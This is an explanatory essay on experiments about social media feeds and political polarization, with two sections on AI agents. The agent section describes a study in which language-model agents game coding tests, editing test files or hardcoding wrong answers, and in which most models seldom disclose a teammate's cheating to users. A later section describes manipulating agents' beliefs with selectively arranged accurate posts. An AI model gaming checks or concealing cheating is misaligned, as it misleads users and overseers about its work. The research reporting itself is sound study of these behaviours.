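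The effect on votes came closer to the registered threshold. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. An effect of that size could decide a close election. P was 0.015, but Q was 0.076, so this result also missed the threshold. One reason to doubt the estimate is that participants' opinion of Trump hardly changed, and that change would predict a shift in votes of only about 0.008. However, the estimate stayed below zero even under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. The result is suggestive and worth testing again, but it does not establish that Facebook helped Trump.

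An earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. News knowledge fell, as it did in the 2020 experiment, but issue polarization also fell, by 0.10 standard deviations, which is well outside the range that the 2020 experiment allows. The estimates for affective polarization are closer, with a fall of 0.06 in 2018 and 0.03 in 2020, neither of them significant.

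Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference on issues. Political information was widely available from other sources during the 2020 campaign, so losing Facebook may have mattered less, and the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 experiment was also much smaller, with 2,897 participants, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Participants in 2018 reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, while phone data from 2020 show that most of the freed time went to other apps. If the self-reports were accurate, the treatments differed because participants replaced Facebook with different things.

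### Agents with a message to open

With AI agents, a researcher can see exactly which agent opened what, and this information changes how the results of *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) should be read. The experiment placed 1,260 agents in 420 teams of three, with each team running on one of seven models. Every agent had its own short programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. For example, one task asked for a function that identifies leap years, but the faulty test expected 1900 to be one. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test file or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. To add pressure, the instructions told each agent that its three previous attempts had failed.

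Each team also had a fourth member, which the researchers scripted. In a third of the teams it posted in the team chat that it had cheated, adding "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In another third it wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report. In the rest it stayed silent. The other agents saw only a one-line notice when a message arrived and had to use a tool to read the message.

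In the pilot, the notice reached some agents too late. The scripted teammate posted its message only after all three agents had run their tests. But 36 agents from the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol submitted their work as soon as they saw their test results. They had decided to submit before the notice arrived, and none of them read the message. Ozer and colleagues then attached the notice to the test results, so that it arrived before each agent's next decision.

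In the main run, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one. The averages hide very different models:

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate | Read the message | Passed the faulty test on first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% | 0% |
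| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 87.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% | 79.2% | 28.2% |

The last column shows agents that had already written the faulty test's answer into their code before the teammate said anything.

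Neither the Claude models nor GPT-5.6 Sol changed their behaviour, but for different reasons. Nearly all the Claude agents read the teammate's confession and none cheated, so they resisted this message under this pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, so its results don't show how it would respond to a confession. It also always cheated, so a confession could not have raised its cheating rate.

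Ozer and colleagues conclude that teammates influence only the models that are still deciding when the message arrives. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol and most Kimi agents, which had already cheated by then, and DeepSeek, which mostly had not and was strongly influenced. It does not fit Gemini, because almost all of its agents tried an honest solution before reading the message, yet nearly all of them then cheated even when the teammate set an honest example. Ozer and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and their evidence for it is a comparison of seven models that differ in many other ways.

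The cheating teammate raised the average by 3.3 points, and DeepSeek alone accounts for 2.9 of them. The effect looks stronger in the statistical model, which compares agents running on the same AI model and doing the same task. In that comparison, the odds of cheating nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 4.46). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 1.16 because they include the AI models that always or never cheated.

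The message also affected how agents justified themselves. In teams with a cheating member, 13.7% of all agents that cheated, including those that had not read its message, called cheating normal practice, compared with 3.4% in teams with a silent member. The message changed which agents cheated, so the two groups of cheaters may differ in other ways. Counting all 420 agents in each condition avoids this problem and still gives a large difference, with 38 agents (9.0%) against 9 (2.1%).

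Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Agents in those teams discussed their tasks in the chat more often (6.3% versus 3.2%), although this was against their instructions, and most of those posts pointed out the faulty test. The warning did not reliably make agents more likely to tell the user that a teammate had cheated. Whether they did so depended mainly on the model. Claude agents disclosed the cheating in about nine out of ten reports, while no other model's agents disclosed it in more than a fifth.

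### Correcting for unread messages

Of the 420 agents with a cheating teammate, 332 (79%) read the message. Nobody in the silent condition could read a message that didn't exist, so the difference in uptake is 79 percentage points:

3.3 ÷ 0.79 = 4.2 percentage points

The counts lead to the same estimate. With a cheating teammate, 278 agents cheated, compared with 264 with a silent one. The difference of 14 is 4.2% of the 332 agents that read the message. For the honest teammate, the same correction increases the estimated fall in cheating from 7.2 points to about 9.

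Exposure can also be defined as opening the message before writing the cheating code. This definition makes sense if the message never leads agents to go back and change their code, because opening it later would then have no effect. If we also assume that, within each model, agents that had already cheated were as likely to open the message as the others, about 65% of agents would have read it in time, and the effect on them would be 3.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 5 points. The same experiment therefore gives an effect of 3.3, 4.2 or 5 points, depending on whether exposure means having a message in the chat, opening it or opening it in time. All three figures are averages across models, and all are far below the 20-point effect for DeepSeek, whose agents almost all read the message.

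All three figures, corrected and uncorrected, could include an effect of the notice. The comparison is between teams that got both a notice and a message and teams with a silent member, which got neither from that member. The notice gave agents a reason to pause after seeing a failed test, and the pause itself might change what an agent does next. If the notice alone had raised cheating by one point, the effect of reading the message would be (3.3 − 1) ÷ 0.79, or 2.9 points. Hartman and Huang discuss a similar problem in research on people, where an invitation to watch a television programme may change opinions whether or not the person watches it.

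In the experiment, teams with a cheating member and teams with an honest member got identical notices, but their cheating rates differed by 10.5 points. The notice can't explain that difference, so what the teammate wrote must have affected the rate, though this comparison can't show how much of the gap each message caused.

Placebo content would separate the two. The scripted teammate could post something of the same length about the format of the final report. EGAP describes an experiment that used a placebo in automated phone calls, with some people getting a message encouraging them to vote and others getting one about recycling. The researchers could see who answered the phone in both groups and compare only those people. According to Hartman and Huang's appendix, this works if the same people would answer either call and the placebo doesn't affect the outcome. The first condition is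 easy to meet with agents, because an agent can't know what a message contains before opening it.

### What to log

A researcher could avoid unread messages by putting the text directly into the agent's context, as Hagar did with stored memories. This design measures how an agent responds to content it has received. It doesn't measure the effect of sending a message in a harness where the agent chooses what to read. That effect also depends on whether the agent reads the message, and GPT-5.6 Sol tends to submit without checking the chat. A study can use both designs to estimate the two effects.

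Where agents do choose, the log should record three events for each piece of content:

- **Delivered:** the step at which the harness made the content, or a notice of it, available to the agent.
- **Opened:** the step at which a tool returned the text, and how much of it. An agent that sees a search result's title and extract hasn't read the article.
- **Present at the decision:** whether the text was still in the context when the agent acted. On long tasks a harness may cut or summarize earlier material, so an agent can open a message and no longer have it when it matters.

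For the last of these, researchers should define the decision before the experiment starts. In Ozer and colleagues' tasks, the first version of the code that passes the faulty test is a better marker than the final submission, since an agent may settle on cheating many steps before it submits. The main analysis should still include every agent in its assigned group, and researchers should use the log to estimate uptake. They can also randomize the step at which a message arrives. If the same message changed DeepSeek's behaviour when it arrived before the first draft but not when it arrived afterward, that would be direct evidence about timing that doesn't depend on comparing models.

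## Filter bubbles and experiments with more diverse exposure

The effect of a post may also depend on what else is in the feed. The best-known idea of this kind is the filter-bubble hypothesis, which the activist Eli Pariser put forward in a 2011 book. According to this hypothesis, personalized feeds show people more and more of what they already agree with, which pushes political camps further apart.

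The filter bubble hypothesis claims that feeds are politically one-sided, that algorithms make them so, and that one-sided feeds change attitudes. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone with only conservative friends would have a one-sided feed even if no algorithm ranked it, and reading it for years might not change their opinions.

### How one-sided feeds are

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what American adults on Facebook saw in the summer of 2020. Meta's software estimated each user's political leaning, and the researchers scored pages and groups by the leanings of their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Like-minded sources supplied more than three quarters of the content for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%.

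These figures are based on who posted the content, regardless of its subject, so a like-minded cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content. Political posts were only about 7% of what the median user saw.

The largest study of political news alone is by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), who were part of the same partnership with Meta. According to Iyer, they followed about 640,000 political news links among 208 million American users. They found a segregation score of around 0.35, which roughly means that if the average site conservatives saw had a 70% conservative audience, the average site liberals saw had a 35% conservative audience.

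News that people reach through social media is also more segregated than news they find in other ways. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, used a panel of web browsing data from 2017 and 2018 to measure how much the slant of the news sites people visited varied from person to person. The index, which is different from the one behind the 0.35, was 0.18 for sites people reached through search engines, 0.21 for those they visited directly and 0.28 for those they reached through social media. But on computers, only 4% of the average panel member's visits to news sites came through Facebook, and the rest of their news was less segregated than their feed.

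### Whether algorithms make them so

González-Bailón and colleagues compared the people who could have seen each link, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with those who did see it after Facebook ranked their feeds. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less after ranking, and less still among people who clicked or reacted. The researchers concluded that the algorithm added to segregation.

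Solomon Messing of New York University disputed this in an exchange of letters, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, González-Bailón and Lazer, 2023). The increase in segregation appears when the data are grouped by website, which treats everything on YouTube, for example, as one item, although liberals and conservatives watch different videos there. In Messing's results for individual web pages, segregation was higher overall but about the same before and after ranking. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that even at this level, ranking increased segregation for links from friends and Facebook pages and greatly reduced it for links from groups. The overall change may therefore be near zero because these opposite effects cancel out.

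In the chronological-feed experiment, Facebook's algorithm showed people larger shares of both like-minded and cross-cutting content than the chronological feed did, and a smaller share from neutral sources. But the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting content was about 2.6 in both feeds, so the algorithm did not shift the balance further toward like-minded content.

Levy found clearer evidence of filtering. In his experiment, described below, he randomly offered participants subscriptions to news outlets on Facebook. Over the next two weeks, participants offered outlets on their own side saw 64 additional posts from those outlets, while participants offered opposing outlets saw 31. Some of that gap could come from differences in how many people subscribed, but Levy found that Facebook showed fewer posts from opposing outlets even to people who had subscribed to them.

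Researchers have audited other platforms by having automated accounts or instructed volunteers record what the algorithm recommends. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) used Twitter accounts that began by following different news sources and then behaved identically. The study found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed itself, but the content an account received depended heavily on the first accounts it had followed.

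Audits of YouTube disagree more, as the literature review in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) shows. Haroon and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and found that recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author, concluded that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they do now (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). Both findings can be right if the algorithm responds mainly to what someone has watched recently. The audits also cover different periods, and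 YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

For news on Facebook, then, most of the one-sidedness was there before ranking, in the friends, pages and groups people had chosen. Pages matter more than friends. In Levy's data, the news sites that people reached through pages were more than twice as segregated as those they reached through friends' posts (0.43 against 0.18). But platforms also recommend pages, groups and friends, so algorithms may have influenced some of those choices. Neither a comparison of feeds before and after ranking nor an audit that starts with a fixed set of accounts can detect that influence.

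### Four experiments that changed the mix

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

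The outcome was opinion on policy, measured on a seven-point scale where higher scores are more conservative. Republicans in the treatment group ended 0.12 points more conservative than those in the control group, or 0.11 standard deviations (P = 0.008). Democrats ended 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers call a shift in opinion away from a message a backfire effect.

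Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with compliance. It was 0.19 points among those who followed the account throughout, 0.31 among those who could answer some of the questions about its tweets and 0.60 among those who could answer all of them. This looks like a dose-response relation, but the method would produce a similar pattern without one. Each figure is a complier effect, so it is roughly the same 0.12 points divided by the share of the treatment group that met the definition:

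0.12 ÷ 0.57 = 0.21 (followed the account)

0.12 ÷ 0.38 = 0.32 (answered some questions)

0.12 ÷ 0.17 = 0.71 (answered all questions)

The published estimates differ slightly because they adjust for other variables. Each division assumes that nobody outside its group was affected, and the three assumptions contradict one another. The figures for Democrats grow in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14, but none is distinguishable from zero.

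Levy's experiment began in early 2018 with 37,494 Facebook users who had answered an advertisement. At the end of a survey, he invited a random third to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. He did not pay anyone to accept. About half of each group subscribed to at least one outlet, and Facebook's algorithm then determined which of those outlets' posts they saw.

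People Levy offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79% more often than the control group over the next two weeks. About two months later, affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among them than among people offered outlets on their own side. On the feeling thermometers, the gap between the parties was 0.58 points smaller, or 0.96 points among those who had subscribed because of the offer. The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions. Comparisons with the control group suggest that the opposing outlets produced the change, but Levy treats these comparisons with caution because people in the control group were more likely to complete the final survey.

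Nyhan and colleagues instead reduced people's exposure to agreeable content. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook lowered the rank of everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups for a random half of 23,377 users. The like-minded share of these users' feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. They also saw somewhat less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. Yet none of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. None of the 272 effects tested in subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

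For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues did not test a feed that was more one-sided than usual, and they note that its effect might be larger than that of a more balanced one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such feeds in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. According to their 2023 preprint, they built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant started with one video and chose each subsequent one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For one group, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the other group got an equal mix of both sides.

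The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. The University of Pennsylvania preprint *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and acknowledges that its design cannot address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people.

### Why the results differ

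| | Change in content | Choice | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from the other side's politicians, media and campaigners | Paid to follow, content not disclosed | 1 month | Republicans 0.11 standard deviations more conservative |
| Levy | About 2 posts a day from opposing news outlets | Unpaid, chose to subscribe | About 2 months | Affective polarization down 0.03 standard deviations, opinions unchanged |
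| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less from like-minded sources | Not told which feed they had | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted instead of balanced video recommendations | Chose among recommended videos | About 23 minutes | No detectable change |

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies found effects on different outcomes. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022), which covers research on digital media and democracy, contrasts Bail and colleagues' result with Levy's and points out that Levy used news outlets. But the outcomes also matter, because people's feelings about a party can change without their policy opinions changing. Bail and colleagues found a backfire effect on policy opinions, while Levy found less hostile feelings between the parties' supporters and no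 effect on opinions.

Levy's result is also hard to distinguish from Nyhan and colleagues' null result. Levy's effect of 0.03 standard deviations is well within the ±0.1 range that Nyhan and colleagues give for most of their outcomes. It also comes from comparing people who got more opposing news with people who got more agreeable news, which is a larger contrast than comparing either group with people whose feeds were unchanged.

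What replaced the missing content may explain part of Nyhan and colleagues' result. The average participant in their control group viewed 267 items a day, and the treatment group viewed 255. Multiplying these totals by the shares of each kind of source gives a rough account of the change:

- Like-minded sources: from 143 views a day to 92, a fall of 51
- Cross-cutting sources: from about 55 to 71, a rise of 16
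- Sources with no clear leaning: from about 68 to 92, a rise of about 23

Neutral sources replaced more of the lost content than opposing sources did. If between 7% and 14% of the added cross-cutting posts were political, participants saw only one or two more political posts a day from the other side, whereas Bail and colleagues' account posted 24 a day. The experiment that changed the overall feed most may therefore have added very little political argument.

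The experiments also differed in the kind of content they showed people. Bail and colleagues note that politicians and commentators are more polarized than ordinary voters, and they could not rule out that Republicans reacted to political elites or to seeing more politics. Their control group followed no account, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of opposing politics from that of politics in general. A placebo account that retweeted nonpartisan political news would have helped. News reporting may provoke less resistance than posts from political elites, which would fit Levy's result and a later experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, in which adding news from ideologically diverse outlets reduced affective polarization.

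Whether people chose the content may also have affected the results. Levy's subscribers had agreed to see a named outlet and could skip its posts, whereas Bail and colleagues paid people to attend to material they had not chosen. Length alone explains little, since the longest and the shortest experiments both found no effect. None of the four experiments varied one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so all these explanations remain guesses.

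The backfire effect could also be due to chance. The analysis included only 542 Republicans, and the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.12 points runs from about 0.03 to 0.21. The evidence for a difference between the parties is even weaker. Republicans moved away from the opposing messages by about 0.10 points more than Democrats did, with a standard error of about 0.05, which is borderline significant.

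Bail and colleagues called for replications of their result and noted that two studies had failed to replicate a related finding, that factual corrections strengthen false beliefs. The three other experiments used different content on different platforms, so they are not replications. Still, Levy's participants saw opposing news for two months without a detectable change in opinions, and Nyhan and colleagues found no backfire among conservatives in a sample many times larger than Bail's. The backfire result is therefore weak evidence that opposing views generally harden opinion.

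### Mix and order in what an agent reads

With an AI agent, a researcher can change one post, leave everything else in place and run the same model again. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using feeds of individually accurate posts about real news events that together suggested a claim the posts did not establish. Qwen2.5-7B labeled the claims true in 0.4% of trials without posts and 57.2% of trials with a feed.

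To find out which posts mattered, Hu and colleagues measured belief on a log-odds scale:

belief margin = ln(P(true) ÷ P(false))

Here P(true) and P(false) are the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, so the margin is zero when they are equal. The researchers showed the model each post alone and compared the margin with its value when the model saw no posts. The difference, which they call the post's belief pull, is agent susceptibility to a dose of one post.

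They then took the full feed and deleted the post with the strongest pull, and separately deleted one of the other posts at random. Six open-weight models, whose internal probabilities outsiders can read, judged 223 feeds about 37 claims. Deleting the strongest post lowered the belief margin by 2.73 more than deleting a random one (95% interval 2.26 to 3.30). A fall of that size would take a model from 88% confidence in a claim to about 33%.

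A model that starts out almost certain can lose as much confidence as a less certain one and still answer "true". Deleting the strongest post changed the answer from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. Those percentages are of all feeds, but the models initially answered "true" for only about 60% of them on average. Deleting the strongest post therefore reversed roughly 26% of the "true" answers, and deleting a random post reversed roughly 8%.

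The average also hides large differences between models. The margin fell by 7.71 in Qwen2.5-14B and by only 0.08 in the smallest DeepSeek model, yet the two changed their answers about equally often (17.0% and 15.7% of feeds). The small model's margins were evidently so close to zero that a slight shift could change its answer. Ranking the models by the fall in margin would give a different order from ranking them by how often their answers changed.

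Hu and colleagues next inserted each model's strongest posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting about the same events. On average, the margin rose by only 0.08, and the interval included zero (−0.04 to 0.20). It rose by 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 0.16 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and both intervals excluded zero. If a post had the same effect in every feed, belief should have risen. A post's influence therefore depends on the posts around it, and adding up the effects of single posts would give the wrong answer for a whole feed.

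The deletion test used a random post as its control, but the insertion test compared each feed only with its shorter original, so some of the change may come from adding any post at all. The researchers also selected the misleading feeds because those feeds had worked on another model, which probably makes the deletion effects larger than in a typical feed. The six models are small and much less capable than those that run today's agents.

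The evidence on the number and order of posts is weaker. When Hu and colleagues grouped feeds by length, from 1–5 posts up to 16–20, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the suggested claims most often at intermediate lengths, but the groups contained different posts, so length may not be the reason. In another comparison, models accepted 77.0% of claims when the researchers' system deliberately arranged the posts and 69.7% when it skipped that step. The step also changed how the system divided the text into posts, so the difference is not purely an effect of order.

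A strong response to one post can be justified. Hu and colleagues also tested models with invented facts, using feeds that did establish the claim, and single posts influenced the models about as unevenly as in the misleading feeds. A reader who wants to know whether an airport has closed should be swayed more by the official notice than by six posts about long queues. An experiment on susceptibility therefore needs some feeds that justify the conclusion and some that don't, or researchers will mistake good reasoning for weakness.

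A study of AI agents also needs a definition of dose that covers more than the number of posts. Suppose an agent reads ten posts, three of them critical of a policy. Its response to those three may depend on whether the other seven are neutral or defend the policy, much as it matters whether neutral or opposing posts replace those removed from a person's feed. Researchers can vary the seven while keeping the three fixed, and shuffle the order from run to run to separate the effect of position from that of content. To measure the influence of a single post, they can replace it with placebo content of the same length instead of deleting it, so that the feed stays the same size.

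## Experiments in which researchers rerank the feed themselves

The experiments on filter bubbles mostly selected posts by publisher rather than by content. Turning off a platform's algorithm is even less precise, since on Facebook it changed the amounts of politics, untrustworthy content and incivility at once. Researchers who suspect that one kind of post influences users can change only that kind with a browser extension, without the platform's permission.

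### How the extension works

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension (a small program, such as an ad blocker, that people add to a web browser) to change how much political hostility people saw on X. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail.

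When a participant opened the "For You" feed, X sent a batch of 35 posts, including five ads. The extension intercepted the batch before it appeared on the page and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picked out the political posts, and a larger one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. The server counted the yes answers, reordered the posts and returned them to the browser. The whole process added about three seconds when the feed first opened. The control group's posts went through the same steps, with the same delay, but came back in their original order.

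The questions asked whether a post expressed:

- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other side
- a biased view of politicized facts

A post with at least four yes answers counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". Before the treatment, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

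Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the server pushed hostile posts down the feed by a distance that depended on their position and score. A post in third place with five yes answers moved down 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so few people would have scrolled that far. In the other, the server added hostile posts. It could not search X for them, so it took them from posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning.

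This design has two advantages over switching an algorithm off. First, researchers can choose to change nearly any kind of content a language model can recognize. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system that let users rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Second, researchers can show people either more or less of that content. If people merely disliked having their feeds disturbed, both treatments would push their answers in the same direction, whereas an effect of the hostility itself should change sign.

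Even with this method, the control condition can change during an experiment, because the control group still gets whatever ranking the platform is running that week. The method also works only in a desktop browser.

### More and less hostility on X

The two experiments ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Their feeds stayed unchanged for three days before the treatment, which lasted a week. In total, 1,256 people completed the final survey (727 in the experiment that reduced hostility and 529 in the one that increased it).

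People whose feeds had less hostility rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than the control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those whose feeds had more hostility rated it 2.48 points colder (−4.79 to −0.17). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. These figures exclude people who answered none of the relevant surveys in the feed; with everyone included, the effects are 1.87 points warmer and 2.24 points colder.

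Neither result is strong on its own (P = 0.035 and P = 0.036), but together they are more convincing because the two experiments had separate participants and control groups. If hostile posts had no effect, both experiments would produce results at least this strong in the predicted directions about once in 3,000 attempts.

The effects probably don't come from participants guessing the purpose of the study either. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and a statistical model that used their answers to predict which group they had been in was about as accurate as chance.

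Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed itself. On a 100-point scale, anger was 5.1 points lower when the feed had less hostility and 5.1 points higher when it had more. Sadness moved by about 4 points in the same directions, while calm and excitement did not change detectably. In the experiment that reduced hostility, the control group saw the survey immediately after a hostile post that the treatment had removed from the other group's feed. These answers therefore measure a reaction within moments of reading. After the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, and these reports showed no effect.

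The evidence on engagement is less clear. In the preprint, people with less hostile feeds spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, and liked a slightly smaller share of posts. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports the drops in time and likes as findings of the published study.

### Two similar effects from very different doses

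The two treatments had effects of about the same size, even though one changed exposure to hostile posts much more than the other. Compared with the control groups, exposure fell by 91.2% in one experiment and rose by 23.1% in the other. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so one treatment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the other added roughly four.

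Dividing each effect by its dose gives very different slopes:

2.11 ÷ 9.12 = 0.23 points for each 10% of exposure removed

2.48 ÷ 2.31 = 1.07 points for each 10% of exposure added

The estimated effect of an added post was more than four times that of a removed one. People may respond more to an increase than to a decrease, but the added and removed posts also differed. The server chose additions from the 100 eligible posts with the highest hostility scores, while the removed posts included many that barely met the threshold. The added posts came from the feeds of people with the same politics, so they probably attacked the other party more often than the removed ones did. The gap between the two estimates could also be due to chance, because their uncertainty is large enough to account for it.

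### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. It tested five ranking algorithms, or rankers, against the platforms' own. Three came from a competition judged by academics. The organizers chose the other two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study. Each ranker could reorder, remove or add posts.

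Most of the rankers promote "bridging" content, meaning posts that show qualities such as curiosity or compassion, or that appeal to both parties. The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
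|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults, outrage and similar content down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political 20% of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
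| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy or news knowledge. The researchers designed Add News to increase news knowledge, but it had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative.

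People also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Researchers asked them, for example, whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and notes that the team never tested the rankers on users before the experiment.

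### How many people are behind the result

The paper reports a sample of 9,386 people, but its six groups add up to 9,709. According to the supplement, the larger figure counts everyone who kept the extension for at least a week, while the smaller one leaves out those who never completed the first survey. This leaves a difference of eight people, which is too small to matter.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 5,700 answered the survey just before the election and 3,739 (22%) answered the last one, in January. Because Stray and colleagues estimated the effect on attitudes from changes in each person's answers, people who answered only the first survey don't contribute to the estimate. Only 53% of the main sample answered a later survey, which leaves about 5,000 people for the result on polarization. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison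 is probably fair, but it describes people willing to keep a research extension installed for months.

The treatment was also shorter than the "six months" in the paper's abstract. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September. The others started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. By the January survey, people had spent three to four months with their new feeds. The pre-election survey drew more responses than the January one, but Add News had been running on Facebook for about one or two weeks at that point.

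The extension also reached only a small part of what people read. On desktop computers, the average participant spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms, while about half of the sample reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media.

### Whether three outcomes really changed

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the study's preregistration, lists ten primary outcomes and leaves blank the field for the smallest effect the study could detect. Stray and colleagues report changes in polarization, experience and time on the platforms. If a treatment does nothing, ten independent tests at the 5% level still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time, and their paper does not adjust for this. The simplest correction would require a P-value below 0.005 (0.05 ÷ 10). Calculated from the published estimates and standard errors, P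 is about 0.002 for the worse experience, which would pass this test, and about 0.02 for the lower polarization, which would not.

The drop of 1.5 points on the thermometer is less certain still. Its 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to just above zero.

The preregistered measure of time was the total across the three platforms. It fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level. The rise on X and the falls on Facebook and Reddit come from a breakdown by platform that the researchers had also planned.

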